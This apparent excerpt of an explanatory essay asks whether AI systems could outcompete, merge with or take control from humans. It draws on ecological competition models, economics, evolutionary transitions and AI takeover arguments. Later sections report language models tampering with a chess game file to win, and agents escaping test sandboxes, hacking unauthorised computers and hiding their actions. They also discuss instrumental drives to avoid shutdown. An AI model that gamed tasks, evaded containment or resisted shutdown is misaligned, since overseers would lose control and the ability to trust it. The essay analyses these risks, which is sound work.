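If only one side meets its half of the condition, that side excludes the other. If neither does, the outcome depends on their starting numbers, according to NIMBioS's *Interspecific Competition*.

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose humans have a capacity of 100 and machines a capacity of 1,000. A unit of machines takes 0.05 of what a unit of humans needs, and a unit of humans takes 0.5 of what a unit of machines needs. Humans meet the condition because 100 is greater than 0.05 × 1,000, or 50. Machines meet it because 1,000 is greater than 0.5 × 100, which is also 50. The formula in *Graphical Analysis of Lotka-Volterra Competition Model* gives the human population at which they settle:

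**H = (K₁ − aK₂)/(1 − ab) = 50/0.975 ≈ 51**

The matching formula for machines gives about 974. Humans have therefore lost about half of what they could have had, while machines have lost less than 3 percent. The table shows what happens when only machine capacity changes.

| Machine capacity | Humans in the long run | Machines in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 77 | 462 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 974 |
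| 1,500 | 26 | 1,487 |
| 1,900 | 5 | 1,897 |
| More than 2,000 | 0 | Full capacity |

Suppose accumulated knowledge lets machines use energy sources they couldn't use before, and this raises their capacity above 2,000. Humans then disappear, even though each unit of machines still takes only a twentieth of what a unit of humans needs. A small overlap therefore gives no lasting protection against a competitor that keeps growing. LibreTexts warns that textbooks are often wrong to say that two species coexist if each inhibits itself more than it inhibits the other. Under that rule, humans would survive at any machine capacity, because *a* and *b* are both below 1.

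Exclusion can be very slow. If the human population can grow by at most 2 percent a year and machine capacity is 2,200, a small remaining human population shrinks by about 0.2 percent a year and halves in about 350 years. If machine capacity is 4,000, that population halves in about 35 years.

The effect on humans also depends on how machines grow. If knowledge doubles machines' capacity by halving what each one consumes, *a* falls to 0.025 and *b* rises to 1, because a unit of humans now takes as much as a unit of machines needs. Machines roughly double to 1,949, but humans stay at 51. In this model, humans are hurt when machines take more of what humans need, not when machines become more efficient. Cheaper machines may still lead their owners to buy enough of them to use up the savings.

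### What the equations leave out

In the equations, machine capacity is part of the environment, like the food in Gause's tubes, but a real data centre exists because somebody paid for it. In the model, a government that could hold machine capacity at 1,000 would keep humans at 51 indefinitely, and holding it at 500 would keep them at 77.

Competition between companies or countries could make such a limit hard to keep. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*, an opinion piece from November 2023, imagines two countries run by AI in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One meets its people's every wish, while the other gives its people less and spends more on resources and technology. The harsher country becomes more powerful, might take over the generous one, and might eventually dispose of its own people. In this scenario, AI systems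 compete with each other, and people lose because supporting them takes resources away from that competition. The scenario assumes that people have already lost the power to insist on their share.

People and machines can also help each other, which the equations can represent with negative values of *a* and *b*. If *a* is −0.02 and *b* is −0.5, humans settle at about 121 and machines at about 1,061, both more than they could reach alone. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *What will humans be like generations from now*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks suggests thinking of people and AI as partners of this kind. He adds that partners can evolve into parasites. His example is social media, which began as a useful way to keep in touch but now takes so much attention that many users lack time for sleep and other people.

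The strength of competition changes with conditions. NIMBioS accepts that treating it as constant may not be very realistic. In Gause's yeast experiments, alcohol from one species slowed the growth of another. Without oxygen, a unit of the first species held back the second about three times as much as a unit of the second did. With some oxygen, the ratio fell to 1.25. When he changed the food for *Paramecium* and another single-celled organism, *Stylonychia*, the species that had been strongly affected became the one that harmed the other. An estimate of how much data centres take from people today could therefore be badly wrong in ten years, but people could also deliberately reduce the overlap in the resources both use, for instance by requiring cooling systems that use less water.

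The clearest difference between humans and machines is that machines need neither food nor air. Scientific American presents this as a reason for some hope, because new ways of living don't always remove old ones. Bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, and some came to live in animals' guts. But growing food takes land and water, which machines can use for other purposes.

### Electricity, land and water

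In its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 1.5 percent of the world's consumption. It expected this to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3 percent. These figures cover all data centres, including those that run ordinary websites. They also don't show that anyone else got less electricity, because power companies can build new plants. When supply can't keep up with demand, data centres begin to compete with households and factories, which then pay more.

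Land is a much smaller constraint at present. The world's data centres would need an average of about 108 gigawatts in 2030. If solar panels in sunny places yielded 20 watts per square metre of ground, including the gaps between them, supplying that power would take about 5,400 square kilometres, or less than 0.004 percent of the world's land. But the IEA's figures imply that data centres' electricity consumption doubles about every five years. If that growth continued, which is an assumption and not a forecast, the panels would cover a tenth of the world's land less than 60 years after 2030.

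Many data centres also evaporate water to cool their computers. Competition for water is mostly local, because a town that shares a river or an aquifer with a data centre can't easily use water from somewhere else. Operators can cool with air or recirculated liquid, but this often takes more electricity.

Bardi thinks competition for land could in principle end with humans "paneled out" by machines that cover the Earth to collect sunlight. He expects a milder outcome, which he compares to a treeline. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above a certain altitude trees can't grow and grass survives. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live. By his estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. He also expects machines to move most of their growth into space, where a panel receives about 1,360 watts of sunlight per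 square metre all the time, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground.

The comparison does show a real way out of competitive exclusion, because separation lowers *a* in the equations. But for humans to survive, *a* has to keep falling as fast as machine capacity rises. At a capacity of 10,000, it must be below 0.01. A treeline can also move uphill when the climate warms, and cloudy land might likewise become worth using once machines had filled the deserts. Bardi admits that panels could cover it. Even in his hopeful version, there are fewer people and they have less technology, because humans have already mined most of the accessible minerals and machines take what is left.

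### Squirrels, snakes and mammoths

The University of Sheffield's *Interacting populations 1* uses red and grey squirrels to introduce the competition equations. People brought grey squirrels to Britain from North America in the nineteenth century, and greys have since replaced reds in most of England and Wales. The two species eat much of the same food, but greys also carry a pox virus that kills reds and rarely harms greys. Reds survive mainly in Scotland, in some northern conifer forests and on a few islands. Equations that covered only competition for food would leave out the virus, and similar equations for people and machines might leave out harm that machines cause as a side effect, such as pollution.

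Boudry extends his point about parasites to predators, which rarely kill off all their prey. He thinks a feral AI could exterminate humanity only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, and he considers this very implausible.

A predator that makes its prey scarce goes hungry, so its numbers fall and the prey can recover. This check fails when the predator has other food. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator. The snakes could keep eating lizards as the birds became rare.

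Humans did something similar to the large animals of the late Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. Mammoths and giant ground sloths bred slowly, so hunters didn't have to kill many to cause a decline. If a herd can grow by at most 3 percent a year and hunters kill an extra 4 percent, the herd shrinks by about 1 percent a year and halves in about 70 years. As the herds shrank, the hunters could live on deer and plants. Researchers still debate how much of the loss came from hunting and how much from climate change, but Bar-On and colleagues count human activity among the causes.

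Boudry concedes that these extinctions are an exception to his rule, and attributes them to a uniquely intelligent species with technology competing against "large and dumb animals". The exception is awkward because the argument about machine knowledge is that humans might one day be the less knowledgeable side. Machines that could maintain themselves would also, like the snakes, not need their victims.

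His better reply is that domesticated AI systems would oppose the feral ones, whereas mammoths had no allies that could match human hunters. This opposition protects people only if the domesticated systems stay loyal and are about as capable as the feral ones. It does not protect people if the domesticated systems themselves take a growing share of energy and land because their owners want more of these systems.

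### Comparative advantage and horses

Most people get their food and housing by working for money, so machines could affect what people eat without needing food themselves. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* reports a warning from David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist, that AI could quietly outcompete humans in every area of society.

Economists have long replied that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can translate 100 letters or design 20 gardens, and a person can translate one letter or design one garden. The machine gives up five translations for each garden it designs, while the person gives up only one. If the person designs a garden and trades it for three translations, both are better off than if each had done both jobs. The person has a comparative advantage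 in designing gardens, despite being 20 times slower at it, because they give up fewer translations to do it.

The theory of comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose a machine designs a garden in three minutes and a person takes an hour. If machine time costs $400 an hour, the machine's design costs $20, so the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If machine time falls to $1 an hour, the design costs five cents and the person can earn at most five cents an hour, even though comparative advantage hasn't changed. The wage depends on how scarce machines are. Copying makes their knowledge cheap, although each copy still needs a computer and electricity. If using land for machines also raises its price, food becomes more expensive as wages fall.

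People might still pay more for a garden designed by a person, as they do for handmade furniture. New kinds of work could also appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Neither would guarantee everyone a minimum wage, because wages would still depend on how much human work buyers want and how many people compete to do it.

The horse, which the economist Wassily Leontief compared with human workers in 1983, is the usual example of what can go wrong. For most of the nineteenth century, railways and factories increased the demand for horses, because goods still had to get to and from the station. Engines then became good enough to replace horses on roads and farms. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but once their work was worth less than their feed and care, most owners had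 no reason to breed more.

People, unlike horses, aren't bred by owners who want their labour, so falling wages needn't reduce the human population in the same way. People can also get income without wages, by owning shares in the companies that make the machines or by voting to tax the machines. They could live comfortably on a small part of what machines produced even if nobody would pay for their labour, provided that they could still enforce their property rights and collect the tax.

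## Could humans and AI systems merge into one evolutionary unit?

Humans and AI systems could in theory become a single evolutionary unit, but they would have to reproduce together. At present, children don't inherit an AI system from their parents, and developers can copy one without anyone having a child. The biologist Paul Rainey argues that a simple rule of inheritance could begin to change this. Humans might then survive as part of a larger unit that they would not necessarily control.

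### Two kinds of transition

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified a small number of events that made life more complex and changed how it stored and passed on information. Rob Brooks gives the change from RNA to DNA as an example in the article that Open Forum republished. RNA had both stored hereditary information and done much of the cell's chemical work. DNA stored the information more reliably, while proteins took over most of the chemical work. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted the origin of human societies with language among these events.

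Under this definition, machine knowledge that engineers can copy exactly is a plausible candidate for another transition. Brooks isn't convinced yet, because although AI systems are growing more complex and working in teams, similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

A transition in individuality is a narrower idea. Units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit, and natural selection acts on the larger unit. Honeybee colonies are an example. They differ, they produce new colonies, and the new colonies resemble the old because all their members descend from a single queen. Human societies don't reproduce like this, even though language changed how their members pass on knowledge. One society may expand and replace another, but in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) compares this to grey squirrels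 replacing red ones.

### How a bacterium became part of a cell

Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a single-celled organism from a different branch of life. The pair evolved into the complex cells of animals, plants and fungi. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which supply most of these cells' usable energy. Biologists still disagree about whether the bacterium arrived before or after the cell's other complex features (Rao, 2026, *Our Eukaryotic Moment*).

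The two partners could probably live apart at first. But once the bacterium lived and multiplied inside the archaeon, its descendants depended on the host's survival. If the bacterium weakened its host, both left fewer descendants. Pairs that worked well together left more, so selection began to act on the pair.

The bacterium then lost most of its genes. A free-living bacterium typically has thousands, but a human mitochondrion has 37, and only 13 of them code for proteins. It needs more than a thousand kinds of protein, and genes in the cell's nucleus code for nearly all of them. Some of the bacterium's genes moved to the nucleus, and others disappeared because the host made them unnecessary. Mitochondria can no longer live on their own. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* describes this loss as typical of units that come to depend on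 others for essential functions.

Some conflict remains because mitochondria still copy their own DNA. A variant that copies itself faster can spread within a cell even if it produces less energy. In most animals, only the mother passes on mitochondria, so a harmful variant stays in one female line and tends to die out with it. If both parents passed on mitochondria, the variant could enter new families in every generation.

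### What would people and machines inherit together?

Rainey thinks outside conditions can make separate organisms evolve as a unit before they have any means of reproducing together. He calls this ecological scaffolding. In his example, bacteria form mats around reeds in a pond, and the gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate. When one mat dies, cells from another colonise the empty reed and grow into a mat like the one they came from. The mats therefore vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, although the bacteria have not evolved a way to organise this.

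He also reports an experiment with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers put equal numbers of each into 60 small wells, where the mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, they discarded the 30 communities furthest from an even mix and used samples of about 100 cells to start two new communities from each of the remaining 30. Even a sample from a perfectly mixed community often has five more or five fewer red cells than expected, and the green strain also grew faster. Yet the communities stayed yellow through 35 rounds. When the researchers chose the survivors at random instead, the green strain took over completely.

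Selection on communities therefore overcame one partner's advantage, but only because people kept choosing which communities reproduced. For a lasting merger, the partners would have to evolve ways of staying together. Rainey imagines that one in ten new communities resembles its parent. A mutation then makes red cells more likely to interact with green ones, which raises the share to half. If every community has two offspring, those with the mutation produce an average of one that resembles the parent, compared with 0.2 for the rest, so they soon take over. In theoretical models, such interactions can keep the mix of red and green cells stable even after the outside selection stops.

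Rainey's proposal for humans and AI applies the same reasoning:

1. Each person has an AI device that learns from them and influences their health, choice of partner and other things that affect how many children they have.
2. A law or custom requires parents to copy what their device has learned onto a new device for each child.
3. The human–AI pairs now differ, and children's pairs resemble their parents'. If some pairs leave more surviving children, their combination of genes and learned settings becomes more common.
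4. Selection favours pairs whose members work well together. People come to depend more on their devices, and the original rule becomes less necessary.

The copying in the second step is essential. If a company gave everyone an identical assistant that never changed, the pairs would differ only in their human members. If children chose assistants without considering which ones their parents had, the pairs would vary, but parents would not pass their combinations on to their children. Rainey thinks copying from one parent would probably work best, as with mitochondria. He also worries that a government or religious group could alter what children receive to serve its own goals.

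People have long depended on tools without merging with them, which might count against the idea that they could merge with AI. Rainey accepts that hammers also change as people use them and affect human survival. But he expects dependence on AI to develop much faster because AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its owner and respond.

He calls such transitions "imminently realizable". That is believable for the copying rule but much less so for its effects. Selection on human-AI pairs can go no faster than human reproduction, so even a combination with a 10 percent advantage would take more than a thousand years to become common. Developers now replace models every year or two, so few parents would want to give a child a copy of a 25-year-old assistant. They might transfer their stored notes and preferences to a new model, but most of its abilities would come from the developer. People could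 become dependent on AI within a few years through habit, but that dependence would not make them reproduce as a unit with their assistants.

### One lasting AI or many inherited ones?

In September 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, took a different approach in a PNAS opinion piece. Its opening, reprinted in Bownds (2025), *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describes an AI system spread throughout the world's institutions. The system learns from people, advises them and probably changes its own code. It doesn't reproduce, but economic and other pressures favour versions that fit well into human networks.

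The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see of such a merger. AI already influences people's partners, careers and access to education. People train AI, which then changes how they behave, and their reliance on it for memory and decisions may make it hard to manage without. The two biologists imagine humans eventually providing reproduction and energy while AI coordinates information. In a passage quoted in a forum post by C C (2025), they acknowledge a major difference from the origin of complex cells. The archaeon and the bacterium that joined to form those cells had both reproduced independently before, whereas people made AI.

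Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, turns this difference into a separate type of transition. A transition is autogenic if a lineage produces the new component itself and then begins to inherit it. Cancers that spread between animals show that a lineage can at least produce a new evolving population from within. One such cancer began as a dog's own cells and now passes from dog to dog as a parasite. AI could likewise become a rival instead of a partner. The article sets out three routes by which humans and AI might combine:

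| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | What a merger would require |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting AI system that people retrain and update | No | Human reproduction would have to depend reliably on a particular AI system |
| AI lineages that copy themselves and evolve | Yes, independently | The AI's reproductive success would have to become tied to that of its human partners |
| AI that parents pass on to children | Yes, with the family | A stable rule would have to ensure that children inherit the parents' system |

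Rainey now says that the first route, described in the 2025 paper, mostly falls short of a full transition because the human–AI combination has no offspring. In an earlier draft, the preprint of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey also wrote that something can become ecologically dominant merely by persisting, but that selection can't gradually improve a combination that doesn't reproduce. An AI system that kept everything it learned could therefore gain enormous influence without merging with humans.

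Rainey also suggests that companies might start to reproduce. A company could store its routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge in an AI system, then copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work with it. The new company would resemble the old one, and market competition could favour those that copied themselves best. This selection could happen much faster than selection among families. But only the AI system would pass from parent company to offspring. Such a company could grow while employing fewer people, so its success would not protect the human population.

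These ideas remain speculative. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Rainey's first paper, described this line of research that way. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the latest article sets out conditions and doesn't predict that humans and AI will meet them.

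### Genetic takeover

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), he borrowed the term "genetic takeover" from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first genes were patterns in clay crystals. In his account, organic molecules formed alongside the crystals, became better at carrying hereditary information and eventually replaced them. Moravec thought culture had begun a second takeover, because people pass on more and more of what matters to them through learning and records instead of genes. Machines that could maintain and improve this culture themselves would no longer need human bodies or minds.

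Machine knowledge fits this picture quite well. *Cognition spaces* (2026) observes that for most of history, words, norms and other cultural information could exist only in people's minds and institutions, whereas language models can now recombine it on a large scale. But the clay hypothesis remains unproven. In the better-supported change from RNA to DNA, DNA took over the storage of information in cells, while RNA still carries copies of DNA's instructions and helps build every protein. A new carrier can therefore take over an old one's main role without eliminating it.

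Szathmáry, who helped define the major transitions, later co-wrote *Evolvable AI*, the paper that warned of AI systems evolving outside human control. He told the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that without action there might be a new major transition in which such systems "replace or at least dominate humans". This could happen without a merger, because AI systems that copied themselves and passed on information in a new way could count as a major transition under his and Maynard Smith's broad definition.

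### Would the smaller partner survive?

Merging could also end human dominance. Rainey notes in a 2026 article that in every known transition in individuality, the parts have lost much of their independence. Humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and having created AI would give them no special protection. Hochberg, however, told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But stability for the whole can be bad for its parts, as in a healthy human body, which kills billions of its own cells every day.

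The smaller partner in a merger seems more likely to survive than to dominate, but it lasts only while the larger partner needs it. Almost every complex cell contains mitochondria or something descended from them. The bacterium they came from therefore has a vast number of descendants, but like cattle, they are not in charge. In 2016, biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a complex single-celled organism, had no mitochondria at all. Its ancestors had acquired bacterial genes that could do the mitochondria's remaining essential job.

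People would be easier to replace if they mainly supplied AI systems with energy, because machines might learn to run power stations. They would be better protected if AI systems relied on human reproduction to spread, but only if the systems could not spread in any other way. Ordinary model weights can be copied without any human births, so the property that lets machine knowledge outlive its holder also works against a shared fate. To create that shared fate, people would have to tie each AI system to a family and prevent anyone from copying it elsewhere, which would give up much of the advantage of digital knowledge.

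Some people, including the geneticist Preston Estep, see merging with machines as desirable, but an evolutionary merger would not necessarily give humans the machines' knowledge. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a combination could evolve as a unit without thinking as one. For example, a person who cannot find their way without a navigation system may still know nothing of what it has stored. For humans and AI to think as one, Shi would require memories that both could use and revise over long periods, and that affected planning and feeling as well as speech, which nobody has demonstrated.

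### The missing dependence

The most direct objection to Rainey's scenario is that people don't need AI to have children. A human embryo without working mitochondria would die, but if every AI system stopped tomorrow, babies would still be born despite serious disruption.

Rainey concedes that humans don't fully depend on their devices at the start, although the devices depend on humans. He replies that full dependence results from a transition and need not come first. The archaeon and the bacterium could probably live separately at first, and became inseparable only after generations of selection on the pair. Parents already pass on phones, applications and subscriptions, so he thinks a society could build on existing habits.

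This answers the objection that humans must already need AI, but it leaves the condition about inheritance unmet. Selection can create dependence between two partners only if the same combinations recur from parent to child. A hand-me-down phone doesn't meet this condition if the child soon replaces it and uses the same AI service as everyone else. An AI-run dating service may affect who has children with whom, but the service doesn't reproduce when a couple has a baby.

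Growing dependence would also be poor evidence that a merger had begun. Rainey and Hochberg compare AI with agriculture, another human creation that changed evolution. Most people would starve without farming, and many crops would disappear without farmers. Yet people and wheat still reproduce separately, and children don't inherit a particular strain of wheat along with their parents' genes.

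## Would more knowledgeable machines take control, and could humans survive without it?

Knowing more than people would not be enough for machines to control them, because control also requires the means to act. Machines could gain control by seeking it as a means to other goals, or because people gradually handed over the work of running companies and governments. Humans might then survive under the machines' dominance, as many animals survive under ours. But most of those animals owe their survival to things that machines might not provide for people.

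### The gorilla comparison

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet people decide whether gorillas have forests to live in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the term "gorilla problem" for the risk that more intelligent machines will put humans in a similar position. The NZ Herald quotes him saying that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that because people are trying to build machines more intelligent than themselves, they will have to keep power over those machines forever. Russell uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

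Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* lists three ways people hold off stronger animals: using tools such as spears and tranquilliser guns, acting in groups, and outwitting them. More knowledgeable machines might be better than people at making tools and planning, and copying would increase their numbers.

An obvious weakness of the comparison with gorillas is that people building AI can test it, train it and cut off its electricity, at least for now. According to the Taipei Times (2024), the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by pure chance about 10 million years ago. They had no such control over early humans.

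For most of the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, people probably posed little danger to gorillas as a species. The danger grew with guns, logging and roads, although human brains had hardly changed. The gorilla comparison is therefore better evidence for the power of accumulated knowledge than of individual intelligence, which supports the argument's first premise.

It is weaker support for the fourth premise, that greater knowledge brings control, because knowledgeable people often have little control. In July 1945, 70 scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan unless he had published surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They knew far more about the bomb than he did, but he commanded the armed forces, and their petition changed nothing. A knowledgeable machine would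 be in much the same position if people controlled everything it needed to act, but in a much stronger one if it ran the armed forces.

### Why most goals favour control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to expect machines to seek control whatever their purpose. He argued, in his thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, because these help with almost any goal. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) summarises the aims that Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro identified. An agent would try to stay switched on, prevent changes to its goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Russell illustrates the first aim with a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is "dead".

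A simple count shows why the thesis refers to most goals. Suppose a machine can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. It can reach the other nine only by staying on. If its goal is one of the ten, chosen at random, staying on helps in nine cases out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version for ideal decision-makers in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

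However, developers don't choose goals at random, and they could try to give a machine the goal of accepting shutdown. This goal is difficult to specify correctly along with everything else they want. Russell also wrote in Scientific American that people who propose switching off a superintelligent machine assume it would be too stupid to anticipate this.

Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's example of a machine given the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent machine might conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Greater intelligence could therefore make a machine safer, if its main concern was human well-being. Hinton says current systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal someone gives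 them. He expects even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control, because that would be the way to get things done.

Russell blames fixed goals for much of this danger. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to defer to people. Suppose a machine thinks an action is equally likely to benefit people by 10 units or harm them by 10. Acting immediately is worth 0 on average. If the machine first asks a person who judges correctly 95 percent of the time, the average rises to 4.5, because the person prevents most of the harm.

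Now suppose the machine has learned enough to be 99 percent sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9.8, but asking first is worth only about 9.4, because the person sometimes forbids a good action. So even a machine that wanted only to help would have less reason to defer to people if it knew much more than they did, unless it remained uncertain about what they valued.

### Does the drive to dominate come from evolution?

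The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American in 2019 that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have this drive because they evolved as social animals, and dominance could help such animals survive and reproduce. Intelligence alone does not produce it, so machines that didn't evolve this way need not have it, however much they know.

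Estep similarly thinks it is anthropomorphic to assume that a machine would expand without limit, because animals evolved amid constant competition and danger. A superintelligent machine with no serious rivals might maintain a small defence and see no reason to take more. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, adds that instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked, whereas natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish creatures.

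These are good objections to the idea that a machine will want power for its own sake, but neither instrumental convergence nor the gorilla comparison depends on that idea. People clear gorilla habitat because they want timber and farmland, and few of them care about dominating gorillas. A machine could similarly take land or electricity from people because it needed those resources for something else.

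A more knowledgeable machine would still need a goal that it pursued persistently to have a reason to take control. Estep says today's large language models have no final goal of their own and carry their users' goals "as a river contains water". Bostrom's classic argument is therefore a poor description of a chatbot that answers a question and stops. It fits an agent that works on one task for weeks better, since a shutdown during that time would prevent the agent from finishing.

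### Are chess engines a fair test?

Boudry's example of chess engines, which surpassed people but stayed easy to control, is good evidence that superior ability in one field doesn't produce a drive to dominate. But it is a poor test of instrumental convergence, because a chess engine can only choose legal moves, and none of them could prevent it from being switched off. Its goal is also complete, because the rules define checkmate exactly. Russell contrasts the simulated board used for Go with the real world, where he sees very little chance that people can specify an AI system's objectives completely and correctly.

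A fairer test gives a general system the same goal and more ways to achieve it. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), researchers at Palisade Research told language models to beat a powerful chess engine and let them run commands on a computer. Some models altered the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. Nothing suggested that these models aimed to dominate anyone, but they found a way to win that the researchers hadn't intended.

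In 2026, AI agents also broke out of supposedly secure test environments and attacked computers they had no permission to enter. These incidents show that general agents can exceed their authority while doing tasks people gave them, cooperate, and hide what they are doing, but not that the agents wanted lasting power or could have kept it, since they still depended on computers that people could switch off.

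### Losing control without a hostile machine

People could also lose control if machines did exactly what their owners asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve human interests as well as they do. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and cooperation, so they would fail if they neglected people completely. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

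| System | Why it needs people now | How AI could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour receives about 60 percent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending | Machines do the work, so people earn less and their choices matter less |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so ideas that destroy their followers tend to disappear | Machines create ideas and pass them on to other machines |
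| State | Governments need citizens' taxes, labour and military service | Governments live on taxes from AI companies and use machines for more of their work |

Competition pushes companies to hand control to machines, because a company that requires a person to approve every decision may lose customers to one that lets machines decide in seconds. Machine knowledge adds to this pressure, because a company can copy a trained model for the cost of the computing, while a new employee needs years of education. Companies that profit can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs.

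Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through share ownership or government payments, but most economic activity no longer serves purposes they chose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land or energy even as the economy grows quickly. Early signs could be misleading. In one of the researchers' illustrations, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

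Their cultural example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, and these entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and people spread most of the conversations, but the case suggests how a pattern of behaviour could persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

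States that get much of their revenue from oil are a partial test of the political argument, because they depend less on their citizens' taxes. Many of them give citizens little say in government. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that democratic institutions can outlast the economic dependence that may have helped create them, though Norway still needs its people to do most work outside the oil industry.

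### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out organised opposition and includes only feedback that worsens the loss of influence, not feedback that slows it. Societies in such scenarios slide towards catastrophe without seriously fighting back, which Jedlička finds implausible because people have often resisted or redirected new technologies.

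Jedlička also points out that people respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. A widespread belief that AI is about to make people powerless could likewise cause strikes, new laws or violent conflict before any machine has that much influence. He calls such a sudden social change a "social singularity", and it could protect people or do enormous harm of its own.

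There are already signs of opposition. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that about 400 scientists signed an open letter in October 2026 asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. But Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice their loss of influence and coordinate to stop it, because apparent prosperity could hide it. The timing of any opposition also matters a great deal. Strikes work while employers need workers, so they would be far more effective early in the process than after machines had replaced most workers.

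### Handing over control step by step

Estep thinks the transfer of control, which he calls instrumental succession, has begun inside AI companies. The companies already pursue most of the aims on Bostrom's list on behalf of their models. They protect the weights from theft and interference, buy chips and electricity, and make each model more capable than the last. They do this for commercial reasons, whether or not the models have any wish to survive or grow.

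As the models improve, the companies let them do more of this work. Estep compares the process to a car with two sets of controls. At first a human does all the driving, and the self-driving system learns from every action. The system gradually takes over until the human's steering wheel and pedals no longer work. Unlike in the car, the handover at the companies could happen without anyone planning it, through a series of separate decisions to save time.

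Estep's main evidence is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, which was above 80 percent as of May 2026. This shows that a company can delegate work very quickly. It is weaker evidence of a transfer of control, since Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. A factory owner can do none of the manufacturing and still decide what to make. Estep's argument becomes much stronger once people can no longer judge the work they are reviewing.

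Estep doubts that the final stage would need a coup, though he leaves open the possibility of a hostile takeover. If an AI system ran a country's power grid, its controllers might not want to shut it down even if they could. If they disagreed with the system, it might conclude that it had both the authority and the better judgement.

### When nobody can take the work back

Persistent machine knowledge makes both gradual routes harder to reverse, because human skill disappears when people stop passing it on. Suppose a hospital has 30 surgeons and one retires every year. A machine then becomes better at operating, so the hospital stops training replacements. After 20 years the hospital has 10 surgeons left, and after 30 it has none, while the machine still has all its knowledge.

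If people decided in year 31 to return to human surgery, it would be too late for the old surgeons to teach in the operating theatre. The textbooks would remain, but trainees would have to recover much of the manual skill by trial and error, or learn it from the machine they were supposed to replace. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss could begin before the machine is ready, through what they call anticipatory disinvestment. Students who expect a machine to take over a profession choose a different one, which leaves fewer experts and increases the need for the machine.

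Professional Go is a partial counterexample, because players improved after machines surpassed them. But Go players can still earn a living because audiences want to watch people play. Surgery is different because patients usually want the best operation available. To keep enough surgeons in practice, a government might have to pay for operations by humans that are slower or riskier than the machine's, and patients would have good reason to object.

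The loss of skill also matters if a machine is hostile. People could switch off the computers that ran a city's water supply only if someone still knew how to run it without them.

### Estep's case for merger

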